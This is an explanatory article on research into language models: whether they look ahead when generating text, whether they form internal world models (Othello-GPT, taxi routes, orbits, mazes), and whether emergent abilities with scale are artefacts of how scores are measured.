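They tested five Qwen-3 models, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. The models had to continue sentences like "Someone who handles financial records is". The right continuation is "an", only because the word after it is "accountant". All five models usually wrote "a" where "a" was correct. Where "an" was correct, the two smallest models always wrote "a", the middle ones did better the larger they were, and only the 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80% right.

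In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" were active before it wrote the article "an". When Hanna and Ameisen set such features to zero in cases the models had got right, the probability of "an" fell. Multiplying the features by five in cases the models had got wrong raised it sharply, but boosting randomly chosen features did not help. Neither zeroing nor boosting the noun features had much effect where "a" was correct, presumably because a model can default to the more common article without using features for the noun.

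The researchers had to rule out two simpler explanations. First, the "accountant" features might raise the probability of "an" directly. But when the researchers froze the rest of the computation so that only this direct route remained, the effect became much weaker. Second, the model might store "an accountant" as a single long word. But the larger models also passed a test with a phrase that is unlikely to be stored this way. After "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", the model has to write "is" because the answer is 1. Some smaller models could do the subtraction but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

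Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, got a similar result by steering, which means adding a chosen pattern to a model's activity. They tested 23 open Qwen, Gemma and Llama models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They wrote questions that lead to one of two nouns, such as "eye" or "heart", and steered each model at the question mark from one noun towards the other. This changed both the answers and the articles before them. For example, steering from "eye" to "heart" made "an" less common and "a" more common.

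Maar and colleagues conclude that look-ahead is universal from 1 billion parameters up, while Hanna and Ameisen describe it as an ability that emerges with size. The results are compatible. When researchers use steering to supply information about the noun strongly enough, a small model will use it. Without steering, the small model seldom has the relevant features active, which would explain why it writes "a accountant".

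### A whole line ahead: couplets

Maar and colleagues also steered rhymes. For each of ten rhyme families, such as words that rhyme with "light", they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 105 first lines. They recorded each model's activity at the end of these lines and took the difference between two families:

steering vector = 1.5 × (average activity for "-ight" lines − average activity for "-ing" lines)

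They then steered the models by adding the vector at a single token. After "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", Gemma 2 9B normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Most models produced the new rhyme about as often as they rhymed without steering.

Adding the vector to the last word of the first line is similar to changing the word that the model has to rhyme with, so a model that chose its rhyme only at the end of the second line would switch rhymes too. The words between the two rhymes are better evidence of planning. To test them, Maar and colleagues deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the same model fill in the missing word. For example, "And stood for years, enduring every" had originally ended in "trick", to rhyme with "brick". If the model chose those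 words to lead up to the rhyme, it should produce an "-ick" word more often than chance even without "brick" in the prompt. All 23 models beat chance on this test.

Hanna and Ameisen ran a harder test and got a mostly negative result. The largest Qwen-3 model they tested rhymed about 60% of the time, and steering got it to a new rhyme about 40% of the time, so it did look forward in their sense. They then took the lines it had written under steering, removed the last word, and steered the model towards the new rhyme again, once after the new line and once after the original. If the model had built the new line around the new rhyme, that line should have made the rhyme easier to reach, but the model did equally well with either.

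The features they traced in the larger Qwen-3 models explain why. These models begin the second line with little preparation. Near its end, features that mark the approaching end of a line activate and draw information about the rhyme from the end of the first line, which leads to a rhyming word. This resembles the improvisation Anthropic's researchers had expected to find in Haiku. In a small minority of couplets, the models did prepare a short phrase, with a feature for "night" active before they wrote "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen conclude that looking several tokens ahead is rare even in the 14-billion model.

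*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) tested whether open models use the line break as Haiku does, by training probes on Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, the probes predicted the coming rhyme much better from activity at the line break than from activity at the first word of the new line. On ordinary prose, probes trained to predict the word eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies, so the models seem to store information about later words when the task requires it.

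Ma and Rui then replaced the activity at the line break with activity from a couplet that had a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, the second line switched to the other rhyme in up to 63% of samples, though the experiment used only five pairs of prompts and the rate varied from 40% to 90% between pairs. But the replacement had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, even though the probes had detected the rhyme there. These models took the rhyme from the last word of the first line throughout. Maar and colleagues had also found a pronounced effect at the line break in only two models, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

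A study that used only probes would have reported that all three large models prepare the rhyme at the line break, and it would have been wrong about what two of them use to produce the rhyme. Haiku's mechanism exists in at least one open model family, but size alone doesn't produce it, since the Llama model lacks it despite being more than twice as large as the Gemma model that has it.

### How the distance depends on the task

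Rhyming is an unusual task, and a model may look further ahead in others. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, trained small models of the same design on different kinds of material. They compressed each model's activity into a limited set of codes and measured how much the code A for the activity before the answer tells about the code B for the activity behind a later token. The measure is mutual information:

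I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ]

It is zero when A and B are independent, and it grows as knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

In sentences from an artificial grammar, where nearby words largely determine what can follow, the value fell to about a fifth by ten tokens ahead. It stayed high in puzzles that required finding a route through a network of numbered points. On short routes, the early activity carried more information about the second point than about the first, as if the model had worked back from the destination. Each puzzle had two correct routes and a decoy, and the early activity carried more information about the correct route that the model didn't take than about the decoy. For a model trained by next-token prediction, the ratio was 7.6 on short routes and 1.45 on long ones.

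The paper warns against treating mutual information as a direct measure of planning. The researchers didn't intervene on the activity, so the results don't show that the models used this information. They do show that training a model to predict the next token can produce activity that also carries information about later tokens. The researchers also trained versions of the models to predict several tokens at once, and found no consistent difference between the two kinds in how far ahead this information extended.

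Reasoning models have less need to look ahead, because they can write out their intermediate work. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to read the final answer from a model's activity while it was still reasoning. They studied Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter model that they had trained by reinforcement learning on the study's 12 tasks. One task was to say whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a sequence. Although the prompt contains everything needed for the answer, the probes' accuracy stayed near the 50% expected from guessing until the model had counted the last digit, then rose above 90%. On easier questions, the probes detected an early hint of the answer, which the researchers attributed to rough pattern-matching.

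Someone who multiplies two large numbers on paper doesn't know the product in advance either, so this is hardly a defect. But it is evidence against the idea that the written reasoning only spells out a solution the model already has. Hanna and Ameisen suggested that reinforcement learning might push models to look ahead, because they have to continue from their own earlier words. A model that can write at length before answering may have little need to do so. However, Maar and colleagues found stronger signs of look-ahead in models with further training than in their base versions, so later training may have some effect.

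### A puzzle that next-token training fails to teach

The strongest evidence on the sceptical side concerns training. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that training a model to predict the next token can prevent it from learning to look ahead, even when the task itself is easy, and they designed the path-star task to show this.

The task uses a star with several arms of equal length, made of numbered points. The prompt lists all the connections in random order and names the centre and one arm's tip. The model has to write the route from the centre to that tip. In an example from a later paper, the star has twelve arms, the centre is 29, the tip is 2 and the answer is 29, 12, 6, 59, 2. Only the step from 29 to 12 is difficult, because twelve points are connected to 29. The easy way to find it is to trace the arm back from the tip, but the model has to do this internally before it writes 12.

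During training, the model predicts each point with the correct earlier points in front of it, a practice known as teacher forcing. Once the centre is given, the loss for this example has four parts:

−ln P(12 | 29) − ln P(6 | 29, 12) − ln P(59 | 29, 12, 6) − ln P(2 | 29, 12, 6, 59)

Every probability also depends on the prompt. The last three parts are easy to reduce to almost nothing. Given 12, the model only has to find the connection that leads outwards from 12, and so on along the arm. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from its trainer. Once the model has learned this trick, it learns nothing from those three parts about tracing the arm backwards.

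Only the first part remains, where a model that guesses among the twelve arms has a loss of −ln(1/12) = 2.48. This loss is hard to reduce gradually because the model must carry out every backward step correctly to get the first point right, and a method with one wrong step does no better than guessing. If there are C candidate operations for each of l steps, training may have to search through roughly Cˡ combinations.

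The experimental results matched the argument's predictions. Bachmann and Nagarajan trained several models, including a large pretrained GPT-2 and Mamba, which has a different design, on up to 200,000 examples. The models fitted the training examples perfectly, but on new stars with d arms they chose the right arm only about once in d attempts. When the researchers forced a wrong first step, the models nearly always followed that arm to its end, as the Clever Hans explanation implies.

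The same models learned the task easily when they had to write the route backwards, from the tip to the centre, so the task was within their capacity. Hiding the correct earlier points during training also worked, but only on some of the easier stars. Later work has confirmed that the training method matters. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) reports that training on several future tokens at once succeeds. *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026) reports near-perfect scores for diffusion models on stars where an ordinary model did no better than chance.

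Bachmann and Nagarajan suspected that the problem extends to tasks such as writing stories, where an author has to settle the backstory before introducing the conflict that it will resolve. They did not test this. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) calls the broader claim "unfounded, or at least extremely limited", because small changes make the path-star task learnable within next-token training.

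One change is to hide some of the earlier points at random. If the model has to predict 6 without seeing 12, it can trace back from 2 to 59 and from 59 to 6. This is a shorter version of the full problem, and once the model has learned it, finding 12 takes only one more step. The model still predicts the next token at each step. Frydenlund's results refute the claim that next-token training can't teach the task at all. But his methods worked less well as the stars grew, so the results don't show that it teaches the task well.

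Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) later found an even more surprising exception in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*. They trained a model to memorise the individual connections of one enormous star, along with the routes to some of its tips, instead of putting the star in the prompt. The model could then find the first step towards tips whose routes it had never seen, with up to 100% accuracy on stars of as many as 50,000 points. It succeeded even when given only the first step of each training route, which should have been the hardest way to learn. The model had come to represent points on the same arm as similar to one another, which turned a search of many steps into a simple comparison. The researchers don't fully know why this happens.

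Large models can also trace short arms without writing out the steps. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, trained models on stars of a single depth and scored only the first step. A tiny model managed arms that needed three internal steps but failed abruptly at four. GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, both far larger, managed five. The researchers could not train OpenAI's GPT-5.4, but it managed seven with its reasoning switched off and a few examples in the prompt.

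Models trained on stars needing six, seven or eight steps never did better than chance, although some models trained on shallower stars could solve stars needing up to eight at test time. So the models could carry out a longer search than they could discover from right and wrong answers alone. Models taught to write out the backward search solved stars needing 20 steps after only 20 training updates.

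The path-star task is therefore good evidence that a training target can leave a gap in what a model learns, as the reader's comment suggested, but poor evidence about language models in general. The failing models were trained on one narrow task in one format. Their failure doesn't refute other researchers' finding of look-ahead in models pretrained on ordinary text, also by next-token prediction.

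### Which reading survives

"Language models predict the next word" is still a correct description of pretraining. It also correctly describes how almost all chatbots produce text, if "predict" just means computing probabilities for the next token. It is wrong as a description of reinforcement learning. It is also wrong to claim that a model's computation never concerns anything beyond the next word, since Haiku wrote a line so that it would end in "rabbit", and Qwen-3 chose "an" because "accountant" was to follow.

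A more modest version of that claim has held up better. Most of the open models that researchers have examined look ahead to a word or a short phrase, and they do longer searches much better when they write out the steps. These experiments on internal activity cover open models with up to 70 billion parameters and one small commercial model from 2024, so they don't show how far ahead the leading models of late 2026 look.

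## Do language models build an internal model of the world?

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, says that a network trained to predict the next word in many different texts "is learning a world model". Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist for many years, has argued that a system trained on language alone will never come close to human intelligence. He has said that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. The two men mean different things by a world model, and the researchers who have tested whether language models have one also define it differently.

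### What counts as a world model

In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes world models as compressed models of how parts of the world work, which capture causes and can be used to simulate and predict what will happen. She also quotes looser definitions, such as "internal representations that simulate aspects of the external world".

Mitchell borrows a series of increasingly sophisticated examples from Jacob Andreas of MIT, starting with a look-up table, which stores the answers to a fixed list of questions. A map of the solar system can show which planet is closest to the Sun, but not where Mercury will be tomorrow. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, can show both. Only a simulator that includes gravity can show how the Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were five percent heavier. Mitchell says the relations between place names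 that networks pick up from text are like a map, and a language model's ability to track who is doing what in a story is like an orrery. She knows of little evidence that language models contain detailed simulators.

Researchers can test for a world model using several definitions. The loosest requires only that a probe can read the state of the world, such as the position of the pieces on a board, from the network's activity. A stricter definition also requires the network to use that information. Still stricter ones require the network to treat two histories alike whenever they lead to the same situation, or to apply what it has learned to new questions about the same world. The same network can pass some of these tests and fail others.

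### A network that learned Othello from lists of moves

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, used the board game Othello as a world small enough to check completely. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves shows only where players placed discs, so a reader has to work out which discs have since changed colour.

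The researchers trained Othello-GPT, a small GPT-type network, to predict the next move in a list of Othello moves. Each of the 60 playable squares was a token. The network received no rules, no board, and no information about which squares are adjacent, such as D5 and D6. They trained one version on championship games, from a collection of about 140,000, and another on 20 million games of random legal moves.

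On new games, the version trained on random games had an illegal move as its top prediction 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network. To rule out memorisation, the researchers trained another version on data that excluded every game starting with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was 0.02%.

They then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. Linear probes, which only compute weighted sums of the network's activity, were wrong on at least 20% of squares, not much better than the roughly 27% on an untrained network. More flexible probes were wrong on only 1.7% of squares in the version trained on random games, compared with about 26% in an untrained network, so their flexibility alone can't explain the result.

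A reader of Mitchell's essay objected that every list of moves leads to exactly one board, so a network that had learned only the statistics of moves might also have activity that matches the board. Answering this objection requires intervening on the network's internal board.

### One intervention, worked through

Suppose Black opens at D6, where the letter gives the row and the number the column. The move traps the white disc at D5 and turns it black. It is White's turn, and White has three legal moves, marked × on this part of the board:

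| | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **C** | | × | | × | |
| **D** | | black | black | black | |
| **E** | | white | black | × | |
| **F** | | | | | |

The researcher now alters the network's activity until the probe reports a white disc at D5, and leaves the list of moves as it was. If the network uses the board that the probe reads, it should now predict the moves that are legal here:

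| | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **C** | | × | | | |
| **D** | × | black | white | black | × |
| **E** | | white | black | × | |
| **F** | | | × | | |

C6 is no longer legal, because it depended on trapping a black disc at D5. The new white disc makes D3, D7 and F5 legal. No real game can reach this position, because after one move there are always four black discs and one white. The statistics of real games therefore don't directly show what should follow.

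Five moves are legal on the altered board, so the researcher compares them with the network's five highest-ranked moves. If the network's five still include C6, which is illegal, and leave out F5, which is legal, that counts as two errors.

Li and colleagues ran this kind of test on 1,000 positions that can occur in play and 1,000 that cannot. They had to repeat the change at each later layer (stage of the computation), because later layers partly reversed it. Measured against the altered boards, the network's predictions averaged 2.68 errors for possible positions and 2.59 for impossible ones without the change, and 0.12 and 0.06 with it. Since errors come in pairs, 0.12 means about one wrong move in every 17 cases. This is strong evidence that the network used an internal board to choose its moves.

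### Mine and yours instead of black and white

Because linear probes had failed, Li and colleagues concluded that the network's representation of the board was "nonlinear in an essential way". About five months later, in the March 2023 blog post *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda reported that a linear probe could read the board after all if it was trained to detect the right features.

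The network records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, rather than whether it is black or white. In the example, the black disc at D5 is "yours" when White is about to move and "mine" when Black is. A linear probe for "black" would have to interpret the same activity in opposite ways on alternate turns, which a fixed weighted sum can't do. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes to classify squares as mine, yours or empty, and accuracy rose from about 75% to as much as 99.6%.

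The discovery also made interventions much simpler. To change a square from "yours" to "mine", the researchers steered the network at each layer in the probe's "mine" direction for that square. This left an average of 0.10 errors, about as few as the earlier, more complicated method. Erasing a disc by steering towards "empty" left 0.02 errors on average.

A probe can read information from a network that the network doesn't use. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that even a single-layer network encodes the board linearly, but that only deeper networks use this encoding to make predictions. Nanda and colleagues also found that from about the middle of the game, Othello-GPT sometimes computed the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. This became more common towards the end, when few squares are empty and most of them are likely to be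 legal moves. Interventions on the board representation still worked late in the game, so the network seems to use both the board and shortcuts.

### A bag of heuristics

These experiments show that the network represents the state of the board, but not how it computes that state. A person would replay the game move by move. Othello-GPT can't do that for a game of up to 60 moves, because it has only eight layers and can't repeat them within a single prediction.

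*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) builds on a 2024 analysis of individual neurons, the network's basic computing units. If someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, one neuron marks B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs". This rule is only a good guess, because A4 may have been legal because it trapped discs along a row, in which case B4 and C4 may not have changed colour. Other parts of the network then have to correct the mistake. This picture, in which the network uses many small, fallible rules about particular squares instead of one general procedure, became known as a "bag of heuristics".

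Singh and colleagues automated the search for such rules. They tried to predict each neuron's activity from the board using a short series of yes-or-no questions, which worked well for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5. They then disabled the neurons that responded to one of the patterns that can make a square legal. For squares outside the middle of the board, the network's probability for that square fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of cases, compared with 8% when a different pattern made the square legal. The neurons do what the rules describe, but in most cases the network still gave the move a substantial probability, so it must have other ways of finding the move.

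The heuristics explain how Othello-GPT works out the state of the board. Singh and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the 2024 analysis, don't treat these heuristics as proof that the network has no world model. They write that it keeps a "linear world model" of the board, updates it, and uses it to predict legal moves.

Mitchell's definition of a world model requires compression. The rules of Othello fit in a paragraph, while the network seems to need hundreds of separate rules, which counts against it having a world model in this sense. But the number of rules inside a network is weak evidence about whether a compact description of them exists. A computer program that checked every square and direction at once would also look like many unrelated local checks, even if a few lines of code had generated them all.

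### Other networks, longer predictions

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the training with seven language models, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. After training on all the random games, every model chose an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time. They then searched for a simple transformation that would line up one model's internal activity with another's. They report up to 99% accuracy in matching positions without any examples of correct matches, which they call unsupervised grounding.

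This 99% shows that separately trained models arrived at similar internal arrangements. It is not the accuracy of a probe that reads the board, although it is close to Nanda's figure. Yuan and Søgaard call this stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes, and a counterexample to Bender and Koller's argument that models can't learn meaning from form alone. However, models that had all learned the same shortcuts would also agree, so the interventions remain the better evidence that the board affects the moves.

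The models did worse when they had to produce two moves in a row. Their error rates on this task were 3% to 6% after training on all the random games and 22% to 37% after training on all the championship games. Errors on single moves don't explain this. A GPT-2 model trained from scratch on the championship games got 5.6% of single moves wrong. At that rate per move, it would have failed on about 11% of two-move sequences, but it failed on 28%.

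*From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) examined how well the original network follows the rules from one move to the next. The total probability the network gives to illegal moves stays low but grows during the game, to about 7% at move 58. Probes could distinguish legal moves from illegal ones and identify which rule an illegal move had broken. These results are only correlations, since the researchers have not yet intervened to make the network break a particular rule.

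### Directions without a map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, argue that checking whether a model's next moves are legal is a poor test of whether it has a world model. Their example is a version of Connect Four with seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, in which play continues until the board is full. A program that ignores the board and picks columns at random makes a legal next move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

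They propose a better test based on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result about simple machines that move between a finite number of states. Two histories that lead to the same state must allow the same futures. For a history s, let L(s) be the set of continuations that the model accepts, meaning that it gives every step a probability above 1%. If the model has the right states, then:

same state after s₁ and s₂ ⇒ L(s₁) = L(s₂)

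Two histories that lead to different states must differ in at least one continuation.

The researchers applied this to Manhattan, taking the start and end points of real taxi rides and generating routes between them on a map with 4,580 intersections. They wrote each route as a list of the start, the destination and then the compass direction of each step. They trained one model on the shortest routes, one on the shortest routes after randomly altering street lengths to imitate traffic, and one on random walks.

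The models did extremely well by ordinary standards. Nearly every next turn they predicted was legal, and 97% of the first model's routes were the shortest possible. Linear probes identified the current intersection more than 90% of the time. But when two sequences of turns led to the same intersection on the way to the same destination, the models often treated them differently. On this same-place test, where a perfect score is 1, even the model trained on random walks scored 0.50.

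The researchers also tried to draw the map that each model's directions implied. They used real streets wherever possible and added a false one only when the directions required it. The map for the random-wandering model had streets running in impossible directions and passing over other streets. As a control, they inserted random mistakes into correct directions at the model's error rate. The resulting map was much closer to the real one, so the model's errors were not just random mistakes.

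Then they added detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's turn with a random legal one and let the model continue. The last five columns of the table give the share of valid routes for each probability of a detour:

| Trained on | Same-place score | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 0.10 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest routes, altered lengths | 0.05 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
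| Random wanderings | 0.50 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The first model apparently failed on nearly every trip that had a detour, even though its score fell only from 99% to 69%. The shortest routes in the training data averaged about 40 tokens, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each step, only about a third of trips would have had one.

The model in the last row, which had the absurd map, handled detours almost perfectly until detours replaced more than half of its turns. Its training data included roundabout routes, while the other two models were trained only on efficient ones. A model can therefore behave robustly despite an incoherent map, and some of the other models' fragility came from the narrow range of routes in their training data.

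Vafa and colleagues also gave the two original versions of Othello-GPT a test designed to expose false claims of a world model. The championship version usually failed to treat different openings alike when they led to the same board. Most claims of a world model in Othello are based on the other version, which was trained on random games. It did well on this test and played nearly perfect games even when the researchers replaced some of its moves.

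### Orbits without gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), a group with several of the same members, asked in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* whether a model can use what it has learned on a new task. They took their example from the history of astronomy. Kepler could predict where the planets would be, but Newton's laws also explained the orbits and applied to other problems.

They trained a model with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, which Newton's law gives as

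F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The predictions were poor. When the researchers searched for a formula that matched the model's answers, they got a different wrong one for each of five samples of solar systems. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), with no mention of distance. A simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

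The planets' masses barely affected their orbits, because each planet was much lighter than its sun and the simulation left out the pull of planets on one another. Predicting the orbits therefore arguably didn't require the model to learn the masses. The researchers partly addressed this by giving the model two examples of the correct force from each system. They also trained another model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and it too produced a wrong law. The results show that excellent predictions of positions don't guarantee that a model has learned the forces, but they come from a fairly small model trained only on coordinates.

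The same paper also covers Othello. When the researchers trained a model to draw the board, the drawing often had errors but still allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real board. They say the model recovers "enough of" the board to do its original job. They also tested models on tiny sets of new examples, in which every board had a random label of 0 or 1. The models did not reliably give the same label to different move orders that led to the same board.

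Yet the original training did help with more natural questions about the board. A transformer first trained to predict moves could then learn to identify which colour had more discs with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for one trained from scratch. The networks had therefore learned something about the board that was useful beyond choosing the next move.

### Large general models

Everything so far concerns networks that learned one small world. The evidence on large general models is thinner.

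In their 2024 paper, Vafa and colleagues gave eight language models puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the arrangement. But it scored only 0.21 on the test of whether it treats different clues alike when they leave the same arrangements possible. The best score was 0.53, for Qwen 1.5 110B. (The paper's text says that no model scored above 40%, which its own table contradicts.)

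The 2025 paper includes a small test of three reasoning models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received a planet's positions at 450 moments and the size of the force at ten of them, and had to fill in the missing forces. Most of the answers were poor. But the prompt did not say the numbers were forces, so a model that could state Newton's law when asked might not have recognised that it applied.

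Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?*, tested four models on mazes. They described each maze in one of two ways: as a list of which cells connect, or as rows of characters that show walls and open paths. They reasoned that a model with a proper internal map should do about equally well with either. These are the scores when the prompt asked the model to think step by step, with 50 mazes of each size:

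| Model | 5 × 5, list | 5 × 5, grid | 9 × 9, list | 9 × 9, grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 86% | 34% | 42% | 14% |
| GPT-5-mini | 30% | 32% | 8% | 12% |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 78% | 26% | 24% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 74% | 30% | 24% | 10% |

Three of the four models did much better with lists, while the fourth, GPT-5-mini, did similarly badly with both formats. The researchers concluded that language models do not develop robust spatial world models.

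A less dramatic explanation for the gap is that a list gives a model the connections it needs for a methodical written search, while with a grid, the model must first work out which characters are above and below each other. Without the instruction to think step by step, Gemini solved 8% of the small mazes from lists and 34% from grids, so the instruction helped it search lists but not read grids. Scoring also required answers to match the stored solution exactly. Some mazes had more than one route, so an equally short alternative may have been marked wrong.

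The researchers also asked each model four questions about distances in a maze, the last of which repeated the first. Gemini and GPT-5-mini worked out the repeated answer from scratch, which the researchers interpreted as a failure to build up spatial knowledge. Claude often pointed out that it had already answered the question and reused the result. But recomputing an answer doesn't show that a model lacks an internal map, since a person who has a map may still check a route twice.

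The study measured only behaviour, and the paper acknowledges that the models may encode spatial structure without using it consistently. It cites other work that found causal world models inside small transformers trained only on mazes. The models tested, Gemini-2.5-Flash, GPT-5-mini and Claude-Haiku-4.5, were the cheaper ones in their makers' ranges in 2025. The scores are therefore a poor guide to how the leading models of late 2026 would perform, and they don't settle whether those models have a coherent internal map.

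### Why the same experiments support opposite conclusions

In September 2025 the science magazine Quanta reported that researchers looking for world models inside language models had found "bags of heuristics" instead. Vafa and colleagues had used the same phrase in 2025, citing the analysis of Othello-GPT's neurons as evidence of heuristics "rather than a coherent world model". But *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026), a philosophical account of what it takes for a machine to understand something, uses Othello-GPT as an example of a system that learned a hidden model of the rules and the board.

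These writers mostly agree about what the experiments found but disagree about what counts as a world model. Some see confirmation because the interventions show that the network represents the board and uses that representation to choose moves. Others speak of heuristics because they require a single compact model that works across tasks, and neither the neurons nor the tests on new tasks reveal one.

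People who disagree on this question also generalise from different networks. The Othello network trained on random games is more impressive because it passed even the same-state test. The championship version and the Manhattan models predicted well but had incoherent internal models. Neither set of results can be applied directly to Claude or ChatGPT, which differ from all these networks in size, data and training.

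Othello-GPT, which was trained only to predict the next token, is a clear counterexample to the claim that such training can teach a network only surface statistics, with no representation of what produced them. A result from a board game does not establish Sutskever's much larger claim that language models learn a compressed and usable representation of the world and the people in it. Tests of general models have so far found inconsistent behaviour, but they used older or smaller models, and most did not examine the models' internal representations.

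### What LeCun is building

LeCun uses "world model" in a sense that comes from reinforcement learning and control engineering. As Mitchell explains in a footnote, a world model in that field is a system that takes the current state and a possible action and predicts what state will follow:

predicted next state = f(current state, action)

A robot with such a model can simulate possible actions and compare the predicted results with its goal before it moves. LeCun set out a design for this in a 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. He wants the system to learn largely from video and other sensory data. It would predict an abstract summary of what will happen instead of every pixel, since many details, such as the movement of each leaf on a tree, are unpredictable and don't matter. In November 2025 he announced that he was leaving Meta to start a company that would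 develop such systems.

When LeCun says that language models lack a world model, he means that they have no component that an agent could use to predict the results of its actions in the physical world. He is not denying that a probe can find a board inside one. Othello-GPT shows the difference on a small scale. Its tokens are actions (moves in the game), and its internal board changes with each one, but it cannot take a board position as input. To use it to predict what a move would do in a given position, a player would first have to find a sequence of moves that leads there from the start of the game.

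## Were sudden new abilities an artefact of how they were measured?

Many readers concluded that the 2023 Stanford paper, which attributed sudden new abilities to the choice of measure, had refuted the 2022 paper by researchers mainly at Google. Later experiments, however, have found abrupt changes that do not depend on the scoring method.

### Abilities that smaller models lacked

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They add that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted such an ability. On a graph of score against model size, scores stay close to random guessing, then rise well above it once models pass a certain size.

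The best-known example is addition of three-digit numbers by the GPT-3 family, which OpenAI trained in several sizes. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey they have since extended to cover work from 2026, take these scores from an earlier paper by Ganguli and colleagues:

| Parameters | Correct sums |
|---|---|
| 6 billion | 1% |
| 13 billion | 8% |
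| 175 billion | 80% |

Wei and colleagues collected many more examples from several families of models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 billion to 280 billion did much better. Some ways of prompting also helped only large models. For instance, asking a model to write out its steps began to improve its answers at around 100 billion parameters.

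Another of their examples is a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model scored no better than chance when its prompt contained one worked example. Its developers suspected that the model's design or training objective was the cause, and suggested trying a model that reads text in both directions. Google later scored above chance with a 540-billion-parameter model that had the same basic design as GPT-3.

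Wei and colleagues thought the model size at which an ability appears could vary. They listed 14 tasks on which models with 137 billion and 175 billion parameters scored near chance, while a newer Google model with 62 billion did better, possibly because its training data was better.

They had also written that giving credit only for exactly correct answers may make a series of small improvements look like a sudden one. On six tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers improved even among small models whose scores were stuck near chance. They still considered the abilities emergent, partly because jumps also occurred on multiple-choice tests, where the model doesn't have to get a long string of tokens right. Jumps also remained on three tasks with written answers when they used measures that give partial credit. And they could not predict from the loss at what size the scores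 would start to rise.

### How a steady improvement can look like a jump

In April 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned the point about scoring into a mathematical argument. Suppose a correct answer has L tokens, and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. Then

probability that the whole answer is right = p × p × … × p = pᴸ

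expected number of wrong tokens = L(1 − p)

For an answer of five tokens, this gives:

| p | Whole answer right | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 17% | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 0.5 |

From each row to the next, p rises by 0.2 and the number of wrong tokens falls by one. But the share of fully correct answers rises by 14 percentage points in the first step and by 42 in the second. Someone who looks only at that share will see little progress and then a great deal, although the model improved by the same amount each time.

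Schaeffer and colleagues then connect p with the size of the model. Researchers have often found that the loss per token falls smoothly as the number of parameters N grows, roughly as (N/c)^α, where c is a positive constant and α is negative. Since the loss on a token is −ln p, it follows that

p = exp(−(N/c)^α)

and
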